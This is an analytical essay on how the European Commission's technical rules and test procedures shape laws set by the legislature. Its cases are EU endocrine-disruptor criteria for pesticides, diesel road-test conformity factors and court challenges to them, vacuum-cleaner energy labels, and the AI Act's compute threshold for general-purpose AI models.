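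Parliament objected by 389 votes to 235, with 70 abstentions. The veto needed 376 votes. The European Parliament's *Motion for a resolution on the draft Commission regulation amending Annex II* (2017) gave two main reasons. Parliament argued that the exemption was unscientific, because a substance designed to disrupt hormones plainly disrupts hormones. It also argued that the exemption undid part of a ban that the legislature had written into the law, and that this ban was an essential element, which only legislation can change. Minutes of the February committee meeting supported Parliament's case, since they recorded that the clause allowed officials not to apply the ban to these substances. FoodNavigator's *MEPs block Commission from widening endocrine disruptor definition* (2017) reports that Bas Eickhout, the Green member who co-wrote the motion, accused the Commission of lifting a ban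 "via the backdoor of comitology".

The Commission gave a scientific rationale for the exemption in its parallel rules for biocides. Insects and vertebrates have different hormone systems, so a product that stops moulting is unlikely to harm birds or people. Germany argued that such selective products reduce the use of insecticides that kill indiscriminately. These are good reasons for wanting the products on the market, but they don't support the wording of the exemption. Species in the pest's own phylum are the most likely to share its hormone system, and the exemption required assessors to ignore them. Accepting some harm to bees and crabs in exchange for less use of less selective insecticides might be sensible, but it is a value choice.

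The Commission said it had needed the exemption to win a qualified majority, according to Scholz (2017), of Parliament's research service. On 13 December the committee approved the criteria without the exemption, but only narrowly, which suggests that the Commission was nearly right. The vote was 18 to 7, with 3 abstentions, and Finland, Greece and the Netherlands, which had supported the July draft, voted against. Opposition from France or Germany would have defeated the text, according to Agence Europe's *Committee of national experts narrowly adopts criteria on endocrine disruptors in pesticides*. Neither Parliament nor the Council objected this time, and the criteria have applied to pesticides since 20 October 2018.

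The same article reports that the Commission had also dropped a plan to allow exceptions when the *risk*, rather than the exposure, was negligible. The plan would have moved the pesticide law some way from banning substances based on hazard to banning them based on risk, but it got far less public attention than the exemption. Staff had argued that the Commission could make the change by amending an annex, without new legislation.

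The exemption remains in the criteria for biocides, which the Commission adopted as a delegated act in September 2017. Parliament could have vetoed that act too, but it may have seen less reason to, because the biocide law's automatic ban applies to endocrine disruptors that may harm humans, while the exemption concerns only wildlife. The impact assessment had argued that both laws should use the same criteria, because a substance's effect on hormones "does not depend on its use". But an insecticide that stops moulting can now count as an endocrine disruptor for wildlife when a farmer sprays it on a crop, and not when a pest controller uses it in a building.

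### What the legislature had left open

On one view, the legislature made the political choice in 2009 and 2012 by banning endocrine disruptors on the basis of hazard, and the Commission only had to define them scientifically. The General Court came close to this view in the Swedish case. The Commission adopted it, writing in 2016 that its task was to decide what is an endocrine disruptor and that lawmakers had already set the consequences. Parliament's veto is consistent with this view, since it blocked the Commission's attempt to change those consequences.

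This view works well for potency. Scientists on both sides agreed that potency is not part of what makes something an endocrine disruptor, and lawmakers had chosen a ban that applies regardless of dose. A potency cut-off would therefore have changed the law while appearing only to interpret it.

The WHO definition describes what an endocrine disruptor is, but neither it nor the basic acts specify how strong the evidence must be before a regulator treats a substance as one. Denmark and Sweden, which voted against the July draft, complained that it demanded "an unprecedented high level of evidence" compared with the rules for other dangerous substances, according to the Food Packaging Forum. Parliament similarly objected that the draft's list of data to consider left out read-across, which means using data on one chemical to predict the properties of a close relative. Parliament argued that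 companies would benefit from not testing, because a substance without its own data could not be identified as an endocrine disruptor.

The guidance for assessors can also raise the standard of proof. The criteria require only that a substance "alters the function(s) of the endocrine system". A draft of the guidance defined this step as a plausible sequence of events with robust experimental support, which is much harder to show. Parliament asked the Commission to bring the guidance into line with the criteria, but Parliament could not veto it. EFSA and the European Chemicals Agency published the final version in June 2018.

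The legislature decided what should happen to an endocrine disruptor, and the Commission and its agencies decided how sure they must be that a substance is one. The second decision is also a value choice, because it trades missed disruptors against false alarms. Member states and Parliament argued about it openly, but in its resolution Parliament demanded only that the exemption be removed and the guidance changed. It criticised the lack of a "suspected" category without making one a condition, and then accepted a revised text that didn't include one.

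### The criteria in use

Campaigners kept asking for graded categories. *Identification of EDs under CLP* (2021), by HEAL, an alliance of health and environmental groups, argued for adding them to the EU's general rules on classifying and labelling chemicals. The Commission did so in 2023 through a delegated act, with one category for known and presumed endocrine disruptors and another for suspected ones. The pesticide law's ban still does not cover suspected disruptors.

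The 2018 criteria have taken products off the market. The fungicide mancozeb, which even the potency cut-off would have caught, lost its approval in 2020, partly because it met the criteria. The 2016 screening, based only on the evidence available at the time, had counted the weedkiller metribuzin among the 37 false positives of the interim criteria. EFSA later found that metribuzin disrupts thyroid hormones, and its approval ended in 2024.

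The Commission also had to give national experts an assessment of how the criteria were working, by June 2025 for biocides and October 2025 for pesticides.

The EU approves active substances, but member states authorise the finished products that contain them, and many EU approvals predate its criteria for endocrine disruptors. In April 2024, in two Dutch cases brought by PAN Europe, the Court of Justice held that a national regulator must use reliable current science to consider whether an ingredient disrupts hormones, even if the EU has already approved it.

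## Diesel cars and vacuum cleaners: when the test changes the rule

The guidance on endocrine disruptors could change how many pesticides were banned without changing the text of the ban. A test procedure can similarly change the effect of a numerical limit in a law. If a law caps a pollutant at 80 units and officials choose a test that understates the amount, or accept a reading of 120, the real cap is higher than 80. The European Commission made choices of this kind for diesel cars and vacuum cleaners, and was sued both times.

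### Eighty milligrams in the laboratory

In 2007 Parliament and the Council capped the nitrogen oxides from a diesel car at 80 milligrams per kilometre. These gases damage the lungs and help form ozone. The cap, part of a standard called Euro 6, applied to new models from September 2014 and to all new cars a year later. An intermediate standard, Euro 5, allowed 180 milligrams because lawmakers wanted to give manufacturers time to plan.

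The legislature left the test procedures to the Commission, under the regulatory procedure with scrutiny. It also told the Commission to adapt the tests if they stopped reflecting emissions on real roads.

The laboratory test ran a car through a fixed cycle of speeds, and diesel models that met the limit there emitted far more in traffic. Giovanni La Via, who chaired Parliament's environment committee, put the excess at 400 to 500%, according to Wired-GOV's *Parliament decides not to veto car emissions test update* (2016). From 2011 a Commission working group developed a road test, in which a portable instrument measures a car's exhaust while someone drives it on ordinary roads. In September 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cut emissions during laboratory tests, which made the road test urgent.

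At first the Commission planned to use the road test only for monitoring. The test needed a pass mark before a failure could keep a model off the market. The Commission's formula multiplied the legal limit by a "conformity factor". With a factor of 1, a car would have to stay under 80 milligrams on the road, while a factor of 2 would let it emit up to 160.

### Bidding for a multiplier

The committee of national officials met on 28 October 2015 to settle the factor. The Commission proposed 1.6 from September 2017 and 1.2 two years later, with the remaining 0.2 allowing for errors in the portable instruments. ACEA, the carmakers' association, objected that a factor of 1.6 would exclude some 80% of current diesel models. In its letter, which accompanies the European Commission's *RDE 2nd regulatory package* (2015), ACEA attributed that estimate to data from the Commission's own science service,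 the Joint Research Centre. It also warned about jobs and about the carbon dioxide targets that manufacturers hoped to meet with diesel.

National officials then named their own figures, according to the European Commission's *Final minutes of the 51st meeting of the Technical Committee* (2015). The table lists some of them, with the road limit each implies for a diesel car.

| | First factor (mg/km) | Second factor (mg/km) |
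|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1.4 (112) | 1.18 (94) |
| Commission's proposal | 1.6 (128) | 1.2 (96) |
| Spain | 2.3 (184) | 1.6 (128) |
| Sweden | 2.5 (200) | 1.2 (96) |
| Romania | 2.8 (224) | 1.8 (144) |
| Carmakers' association | above 2.5 (above 200) | about 1.8 (144) |
| Adopted | 2.1 (168) | 1.5 (120) |

Several governments therefore wanted the first road limit to be higher than the old Euro 5 limit of 180 milligrams. Romania argued that the stricter and looser options would cause almost the same amount of pollution.

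The chair offered a factor of 2.1 followed by 1.5. A majority would not accept this, mostly because they found it too strict. The chair then offered 2.1 followed by a factor of 1.0 plus a "measurement tolerance" of 0.5, which the Commission would review every year. The second road limit was still 120 milligrams, as in the first offer. The new offer and other concessions, such as confidentiality for manufacturers' emission control strategies, persuaded the committee to approve the text.

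The allowance for instrument error had therefore risen from 0.2 to 0.5 within one meeting. The minutes mention no new data on the instruments.

Parliament's environment committee wanted to block the measure. It called the factors a "de facto blanket derogation" from the legal limits and cited an estimate of 75,000 premature deaths in Europe from nitrogen dioxide, according to the European Parliament's *Emissions from light passenger and commercial vehicles (Euro 6)*. The legal affairs committee judged the plan unlawful the evening before the plenary vote, according to a press report archived on News Sniffer. On 3 February 2016, the plenary rejected the objection by 323 votes to 317, with 61 abstentions.

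The objection fell 59 votes short of the 376 needed for a veto, so the vote was less close than it looks. La Via, whose committee had tabled the objection, welcomed the result. Parliament's threat of a veto had led the Commission to promise a dated review clause and propose a reform of how the EU approves cars, but not to lower the factor.

### Instrument error and time for industry

When it set the 2.1 factor, the European Commission wrote in the preamble to *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) that it was introducing the requirements in steps "to allow manufacturers to gradually adapt". It had also told Parliament that the diesel cars then in production could not improve much in the short term.

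In court the Commission explained the figure differently. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Arrêt du Tribunal (neuvième chambre élargie)* (2018), the Commission split the 2.1 into the legal limit (1), a technical margin for the instruments (0.5) and a statistical margin for differences between test drives (0.6). It had chosen the total from a range of 1.6 to 2.2 that the Joint Research Centre had modelled. It told the judges that a drive on a summer afternoon in Estonia could give quite different results from one on a winter morning in Luxembourg.

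The judges were not persuaded by the reasons for the 0.6. They wrote that if drives vary too much, the remedy is a more representative route or more drives, and that the Commission had already written about 120 pages on how to conduct the test. They added that the law did not set a higher limit for Luxembourg than for Estonia.

Engineers can measure instrument error by running the portable device alongside laboratory equipment and comparing the readings. As evidence came in, the margin for this error fell from 0.5 to 0.43 and then, in 2023, to 0.1. The European Commission based the 2023 cut on two reviews by the Joint Research Centre. The cut shows that regulators can settle this part of the multiplier with data, though it does not prove that 0.5 was too generous in 2015, since the instruments may have improved.

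The committee could not have worked out from data how much time to give the industry, because that depended on how many models, jobs and sales Europe was prepared to lose for cleaner air a few years sooner. The legislature had already made that choice when it gave manufacturers seven years' notice of the 80-milligram limit and an easier standard to meet in the meantime. The committee gave them more time without going back to the legislature.

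Even a well-measured instrument error leaves a choice about who should bear it. The judges worked with an error of a third, so that a reading of 120 could mean true emissions of anything from 80 to 160. With such an instrument and a legal limit of 80, the pass mark decides which mistakes the test makes:

| Pass mark (mg/km) | Highest true emissions that could pass | Lowest true emissions that could fail |
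|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 40 |
| 80 | 107 | 53 |
| 120 | 160 | 80 |

With a pass mark of 120, or 1.5 times the limit, no car that meets the limit can fail, but a car that emits twice the limit can pass. With a pass mark of 60, no car over the limit can pass, but some cars that emit half the limit fail. The Commission defended the factor of 1.5 partly by arguing that it must not refuse a car that complies with the law. That is a reasonable argument, but it means that the people who breathe the exhaust bear all of the measurement error.

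### The cities' lawsuit

Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which had all restricted traffic to reduce pollution, sued to annul the factors. The General Court ruled for them on 13 December 2018. It found that manufacturers had to meet the 80-milligram limit in normal use, and therefore in a road test as well, so the Commission had changed the limit by multiplying it. Only the legislature could do that, because the limit was an essential element of the 2007 law, and the central one.

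The judges said that the Commission could have corrected the instrument's readings, but not the limit. This distinction is weak on its own, because dividing every reading by 1.5 and comparing it with 80 passes the same cars as comparing the raw reading with 120. Their point about the size of the margin of error is stronger. They accepted corrections when the margin is narrow enough for the test to show, with reasonable reliability, whether a car meets the limit. A margin of 0.5 was too wide for that.

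The Commission had argued that the factors were not a licence to pollute, because the laboratory limit still applied and the road test was an additional requirement. This was true compared with what cars actually emitted in 2015, and DieselNet, a reference site on emission rules, credits the road test with forcing manufacturers to fit more robust controls. But the law had required manufacturers since 2007 to limit emissions in normal use, and the Commission had relaxed that requirement.

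The General Court left the factors in force until twelve months after any appeal had failed (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities*, 2018). Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed and won. On 13 January 2022 the Court of Justice held that the cities had no right to sue (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court*, 2022).

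A private party or a city can challenge a general EU rule only if the rule concerns it directly. The General Court thought this one did, because a directive barred member states from restricting the "circulation" of cars that met EU standards, so a city could not keep out a diesel car that had passed the road test. According to Climate Case Chart's *Germany v Ville de Paris and Others*, the Court of Justice read the directive as governing the sale of new vehicles, not their later use. Cities could still restrict such cars, so the factors did not directly concern them.

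The cities therefore lost the case but learned that they could ban the cars. A ban restricts people who have already bought an EU-approved car, whereas a stricter test would have restricted the manufacturer.

The Court of Justice never decided whether the factors were lawful. The last period in which manufacturers could use the 2.1 factor had ended two weeks before the ruling, so the annulment never affected any cars. After the 2018 judgment, the European Commission had proposed that Parliament and the Council write the factors into the 2007 law themselves. They had not agreed by January 2022, and the ruling made the change unnecessary. The Commission kept adjusting the margin through its own regulations, and its cut to 0.1 brought the road limit down to 88 milligrams. Lawmakers replaced the 2007 law with the Euro 7 regulation in 2024.

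### An empty dust bag

The vacuum cleaner case concerned the conditions of a test, not a multiplier. A 2010 directive on energy labels was meant to inform buyers how much energy a product consumes "during use". In May 2013 the Commission adopted a delegated act for vacuum cleaners, and from September 2014 every machine on sale had to carry a label grading its energy efficiency. Laboratories measured energy use with an empty bag or bin.

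Dyson, a British company that makes only bagless vacuum cleaners, argued that a bagged machine loses suction as the bag fills and the motor then uses more energy. As an invented example, suppose a bagged machine uses 26 kilowatt-hours a year when empty and 35 when partly full, while a bagless one uses 30 and 31. A test with empty machines ranks the bagged one first, though it costs more to run in an ordinary home. The test also gives its manufacturer no reason to fix the loss of suction.

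Dyson sued in October 2013, and the General Court dismissed the case two years later. The court applied its usual light review of technical judgements and asked whether Dyson had shown that a better test existed. A European standard described a test with a dust-loaded bin, but the judges doubted that it was reproducible. In their view, reproducibility required several laboratories to test the same sample and get matching results, and they wrote that Dyson had pointed to only one laboratory test.

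The Court of Justice of the European Union set aside most of that judgment in its *Judgment of the Court (Ninth Chamber) of 11 May 2017* (2017). It found that the lower court had misstated Dyson's evidence, which referred to several tests in several laboratories. The lower court had also never explained why a report from an accredited laboratory did not count.

The General Court's more important error was answering the wrong question. Dyson had argued that the Commission lacked the power to choose a test that used empty vacuum cleaners, but the court ruled on whether the Commission had used its power badly. This mattered because judges defer to the Commission on how it uses a power, but decide for themselves how far the power extends.

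Dyson won on that question. The Court of Justice held that informing buyers about consumption during use was an essential aim of the directive and a political choice by the legislature. It noted that the directive repeats the words "during use" in its statement of purpose and where it delegates the power, and relies on accurate information to steer people towards machines that consume less. A label based on unrealistic conditions could steer them towards machines that consume more. The Commission therefore had to choose a test as close as possible to actual use, with the bin filled to some level, as long as the results were scientifically valid.

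When the case returned to the General Court of the European Union, the judges turned this into two conditions, requiring a test to be both realistic and scientifically valid. In *Dyson v Commission* (2018), they found that testing vacuum cleaners empty was not realistic, so they did not consider whether it was valid. They added that if no realistic test was scientifically valid, the Commission could have asked the legislature to change the directive. On 8 November 2018 they annulled the whole regulation because all the information on the label depended on the test.

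The Commission had a serious argument for testing vacuum cleaners empty. Studies by Cenelec, the European standards body for electrical products, had led it to conclude that only an empty test gave comparable results in different laboratories. If laboratories get different results for the same machine, the label misleads buyers too, and an inspector can hardly prove that a manufacturer's grade is false. But the Commission weakened its case by requiring a dust-loaded test in a separate regulation on how long the motors last.

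Making a test more realistic often makes it less repeatable, and how much of one to give up for the other is a value choice. The General Court held that the legislature had set a minimum of realism that the Commission could not go below. As a result, vacuum cleaners lost their energy label altogether. *Vacuum cleaners energy labelling annulled effective immediately* (2019), by the compliance firm ProductIP, explains that labels could return only under a new regulation. Environmental campaigners objected to losing the whole scheme, according to EEB's *EU court annuls energy labels for vacuum cleaners* (2018).

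While the label existed, buyers had no easy way to learn that vacuum cleaners were tested with an empty bag. Dyson had also sued a competitor, BSH, for not mentioning this. In July 2018 the Court of Justice held that sellers did not have to disclose the test conditions and could not add their own labels if these might confuse people (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Not providing consumers with information on the testing conditions*, 2018).

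### What else a test rule settles

The conditions of a test, whether for a car or an AI model, can matter as much as the pass mark. The road test had to exclude extreme driving, so officials set a limit based on speed and acceleration. Shortly before the October 2015 vote, they changed the limit to allow more aggressive driving in towns. ACEA complained that the evidence was a small trial in one member state, and that the new limit was just the average of that trial's result and an independent expert's. ACEA estimated that the change added 0.3 to 1.0 to the conformity factor a car would need. The group had an interest in a high estimate, but even 0.3 is more than half the gap between the Commission's 1.6 and the final 2.1, the figure that almost all the public argument was about.

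Rule-makers also choose who runs the test and which products are tested. For the road test, a manufacturer groups similar models into a "family", and only some of them are driven on the road. Each of these must pass, normally in a single drive. This is cheaper than testing every model, but it makes the result depend heavily on how the manufacturer groups them. For vacuum cleaners, the supplier declared the grade on the label and national authorities could check it, which is one reason the Commission cared so much about having a test that any laboratory could repeat.

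Finally, the rules on standing determine who can sue. Dyson could challenge the regulation because it set what the company had to print on its own products. Cities with polluted air lacked standing, and a resident with asthma would have had no better chance. Member states and Parliament could have sued, but most governments had just voted for the factors, and Parliament, which had declined to object, did not sue either.

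This gives manufacturers an advantage, because a test that is too strict or favours a competitor directly affects a company with the right and the money to sue, while the harm from a lax test falls on people who mostly have neither. Since 2021 environmental groups have had a partial remedy, the kind of review request that six of them made over glyphosate. Everyone else usually has to challenge a national measure in a national court and hope that the judge refers the EU rule to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

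## The EU's compute threshold for general-purpose AI

In the AI Act, Parliament and the Council set a compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) to identify the general-purpose models that carry extra duties because of systemic risk. The Commission has since published its own rules on how to count the operations. This division of work is much like the one for diesel cars, where the legislature set the limit and the Commission changed its effect through the test, except that under the AI Act the Commission may also change the limit.

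### The threshold and the powers around it

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume that a model has them if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the training data, the training compute, benchmark results and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. The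 Commission says in its advice on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can also be decisive.

A provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but that argument has to rest on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The provider therefore bears the burden of proof above 10²⁵, while the Commission has to justify designating a model below it. As in the benzene case, the burden of proof matters most when evidence is poor, as it usually is for a new AI model.

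Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary", so that it reflects the state of the art. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant changes.

Under Article 97, this power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews for further five-year periods unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either of them can revoke it at any time. As with other delegated acts, they can block a change but not amend it. If the Commission proposed 10²⁶ and most members of Parliament preferred 3 × 10²⁵, they could only accept 10²⁶ or, with 361 votes, keep 10²⁵.

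The veto also gives lawmakers no hold over inaction. If the Commission never proposes a change, 10²⁵ stays and there is nothing to block.

### How lawmakers arrived at 10²⁵

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council each added rules for them in their negotiating positions, but neither included a compute threshold. The threshold emerged from closed negotiations in late 2023, which ended in a deal that December. A few weeks earlier, a US executive order had set a reporting threshold ten times higher.

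Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, calls training compute a relevant approximation of a model's capabilities and says that the threshold should change over time. It does not explain why the number is 10²⁵ instead of half or double that. After the deal, the Commission said that the threshold captured OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, the strongest models of the day. That fits the view in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, that the negotiators "likely" wanted to capture models as capable as the best ones at the time of drafting.

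The Joint Research Centre had advised on the Act since 2020, but it began its detailed study of the rules for general-purpose models only after the December deal. One clear conclusion was that more scientific work was needed. Elected lawmakers made this value choice themselves, which is not true of most maximum levels in food, but they made it quickly and with little evidence. Parliament approved the Act as a whole in March 2024, by 523 votes to 46.

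### Counting the operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter it uses. During training, the computer then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

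training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, according to Erben and colleagues, so the shortcut is off by about 6%. The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token.

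A regulator who doesn't know a model's size can estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed the developer achieved and the training time. Nvidia's H100 chip, which Meta used for Llama 3.1, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 such chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days.

The two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both results and take the geometric mean. A provider close to the threshold could be over it by one method and under it by the other, but deciding which operations to count is a much bigger problem.

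### What belongs in the total

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text that another model has generated. Suppose a company trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 16 trillion tokens. One trillion of those tokens came from a model with 400 billion parameters, which generated ten drafts for every one the company kept. Generating each token takes two operations per parameter, so the ten trillion tokens of drafts took 8 × 10²⁴ operations.

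| What the company counts | Total operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Training and the drafts it kept | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Training and every draft | 1.28 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data if a developer could reuse that data for other models. They compare such data to human-written text, since nobody counts what went into producing that either. They also point out that an auditor would struggle to tell which model wrote the data or how many drafts the developer discarded. Recital 111, however, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Erben and colleagues' approach is easier to enforce, but it would let a company move a growing share of its compute outside the total.

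They would count the compute used to generate data that is useful only to the model in training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 540 times as many operations as learning from that move. A rule that ignored the search would miss nearly all of such a system's compute.

Merged models raise a similar problem. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ operations, into one larger model, the total could be counted as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues recommend using the largest single figure, because combining models tends to pool their existing abilities. The combined model would then be exactly at the threshold, not above it, so the presumption wouldn't apply. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way, and would reconsider if anyone did. For other kinds of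 merging, such as averaging specialised versions of one base model, they recommend adding up the compute that is unique to each version. These suggestions are sensible, but adopting any of them also means deciding whether regulators should risk missing a capable model or burdening an ordinary one.

### The Commission's guidelines of July 2025

A model can be classed as posing systemic risk only if it is a general-purpose model, which the Act defines without a numerical threshold, as one that "displays significant generality". Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally qualifies if its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Epoch AI, which tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models at that level and another 126 that might reach it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed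 a general purpose AI model or not*.

The Commission's consultation draft, published a few months earlier, had used 10²², as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows. The Commission changed the number by a factor of ten after a short consultation, without needing approval from Parliament or the Council. A tenfold change to the 10²⁵ threshold would need a delegated act, which either body could block.

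The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes a provider itself if its changes use more than a third of the compute used for the original. If it cannot find out that figure and the original is a model with systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, when the Commission was drafting this rule, its AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, knew of no modification large enough to bring a company into the systemic-risk category.

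A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than a new model needs to cross the threshold. The research institute AllenAI adapted Llama 3.1 405B into a model called Tülu, and one stage trained it to prefer better answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly one 80,000th of the original training. It produced only a small overall gain, but they warn that techniques like it, which use little compute, can greatly improve particular abilities that matter for systemic risk. The Commission adopted the one-third rule in a document that nobody could veto. It chose to spare the many businesses that adapt models on a small scale, and accepted that someone could use little compute to make a model more dangerous and still not count as a provider.

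### The most advanced few, or every model above a level of danger

Erben and colleagues describe setting the threshold as a balance between which models and risks the regulator wants to capture, how many staff it has, and what the duties cost providers. They call such questions "difficult to answer from a purely scientific perspective". They nevertheless recommend that regulators use the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models and raise it to 10²⁶ for that purpose.

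Their main reason is that 10²⁵ would catch too many models, including older ones that "likely do not pose systemic risks". They offer little evidence for that judgement about risk, and elsewhere say the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk is poorly understood. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ between August 2025 and August 2026 were also very uncertain, ranging from 25 to 2,007. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028.

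The AI Office has limited capacity. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the unit didn't grow, each person would have three to nine models to handle by the end of 2028. With 15 models, the unit would have more than two people for each. Examining 15 models carefully may well protect the public better than examining 300 briefly.

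But if staffing determines the threshold, whoever sets the AI Office's budget also decides how much risk people should accept. Regulators would not raise the limit on lead in baby food because a laboratory was short of chemists. Article 51 also fits poorly with the staffing argument, since it lets the Commission amend the threshold to reflect the state of the art, which does not include a shortage of staff. In practice, the Commission could probably justify the same number by pointing to the growth of the largest training runs.

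Choosing the most advanced 10 or 20 models also differs from choosing every model above a given level of danger. A top-20 ranking includes 20 models even if all of them are harmless, and it leaves out at least 30 dangerous models if there are 50. Over time, the two aims require changing the threshold in opposite directions. Erben and colleagues estimated that training compute grew four to five times a year between 2018 and 2024, which would push a threshold for the most advanced models up. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about sixfold a year, which would push a threshold for a fixed level of ability down.

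The table assumes that training compute grows 4.5 times a year, that efficiency improves sixfold a year, and that both thresholds start at 10²⁵ in 2023.

| Year | Threshold that keeps pace with the largest training runs | Threshold that catches any model as able as a 10²⁵ model of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2025 | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 2026 | 9.1 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²² |

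After three years, the thresholds differ by a factor of about 20,000. The lower one is below the 10²³ that the Commission normally requires before it treats a model as general-purpose. The exact figures are unreliable, because the sixfold rate comes from benchmark scores and may not hold for small models. But even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, the lower threshold would have to fall to about 4 × 10²³.

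The Act supports both a moving threshold and a fixed one. It ties "high impact capabilities" to the most advanced models and directs the Commission to follow the state of the art, which favours a moving threshold. But it defines systemic risk by a model's reach or its actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society, which favours a fixed one, because a model from 2023 does not become harmless when better ones exist. Erben and colleagues reply that society may adapt, for instance by using newer models to defend against older ones. That is plausible for some harms, such as attacks on software that defenders can patch, and less so for others. They ask the regulator whether the goal is to learn "what is coming down the pipeline" or to capture every model at a given level of ability. The Commission has not publicly answered.

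The study also considers a threshold that adjusts itself, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. The Commission would not have to keep revising the number, but companies could manipulate it. If one company announced a run of 5 × 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁶ and its smaller competitors would drop out of the category. The study favors continuous assessment by a permanent expert body and suggests reviews twice a year.

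### Who would gain from 10²⁶

Industry lobbyists have asked for the same tenfold increase, arguing that the 10²⁵ threshold covers less capable models than lawmakers intended. Under the higher threshold, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, would lose its presumption of systemic risk, as would other models that were near the frontier two or three years ago and have since fallen well behind. The change looks reasonable for these models, since their providers would no longer have to assess risks that newer models pose to a greater degree.

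But some of the newest and strongest models would drop out as well. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the article by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Kaplan adds that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute have usually been too high.

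Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 to focus on a small number of truly advanced models. By the end of 2026, that threshold would exclude several such models, because at least one leading company improved its models mostly through better methods rather than much larger training runs. The upper column of a forecast like the one above is too high for the same reason.

The Commission could still designate an excluded model under Annex XIII, because a model that matches the most advanced ones has high-impact capabilities whatever its compute. But the Commission's small staff would have to make the case for each model, and they would usually learn about a model later than they do now. Under the current threshold, a provider has to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues think a provider normally knows this shortly before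 the main training run, when it commits the chips and the money. A provider does not have to announce that its next model will be very capable but efficient.

The change would also alter competition between developers. Suppose one company needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to build a model and a more skilled competitor builds an equally capable one with 8 × 10²⁵. At a threshold of 10²⁶, only the less efficient company would face the presumption, although both models pose the same risk. Every compute threshold treats some companies with equally capable models differently, but the companies near 10²⁵ are mostly not the leading ones.

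Smaller developers would gain most from raising the threshold to 10²⁶ operations. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million in chip time, so the higher threshold would exempt a company that spent, very roughly, less than $70 million on a model. A start-up that spends $10 million on training may find the duties a large extra cost, while a company that spends hundreds of millions will hardly notice them. The change would be worse for people exposed to harm from a model that the AI Office hasn't examined. They would be hard to identify in advance and would have no realistic way to challenge the change in court, for the same reason that the cities could not challenge the diesel factors.

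### Compute as a first filter

The best defence of compute thresholds gives them a fairly limited role. Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that regulators should use compute to find models that might be risky, then examine those models through notification, evaluations and risk assessments, and choose safeguards based on the results. (Heim also co-wrote the later study for the Joint Research Centre, which has the same main title.) Compute suits the first step because a developer can estimate it before training, an outsider can check it without seeing the model's design, and developers cannot reduce it without making the model less capable. Using compute also concentrates regulation on companies with money.

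There was solid evidence linking training compute to ability. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models in which larger training runs led to better predictions of the next word. Better prediction goes along with higher combined scores on many tests, though it is not the same as being dangerous. Compute predicts performance on any single task much less well.

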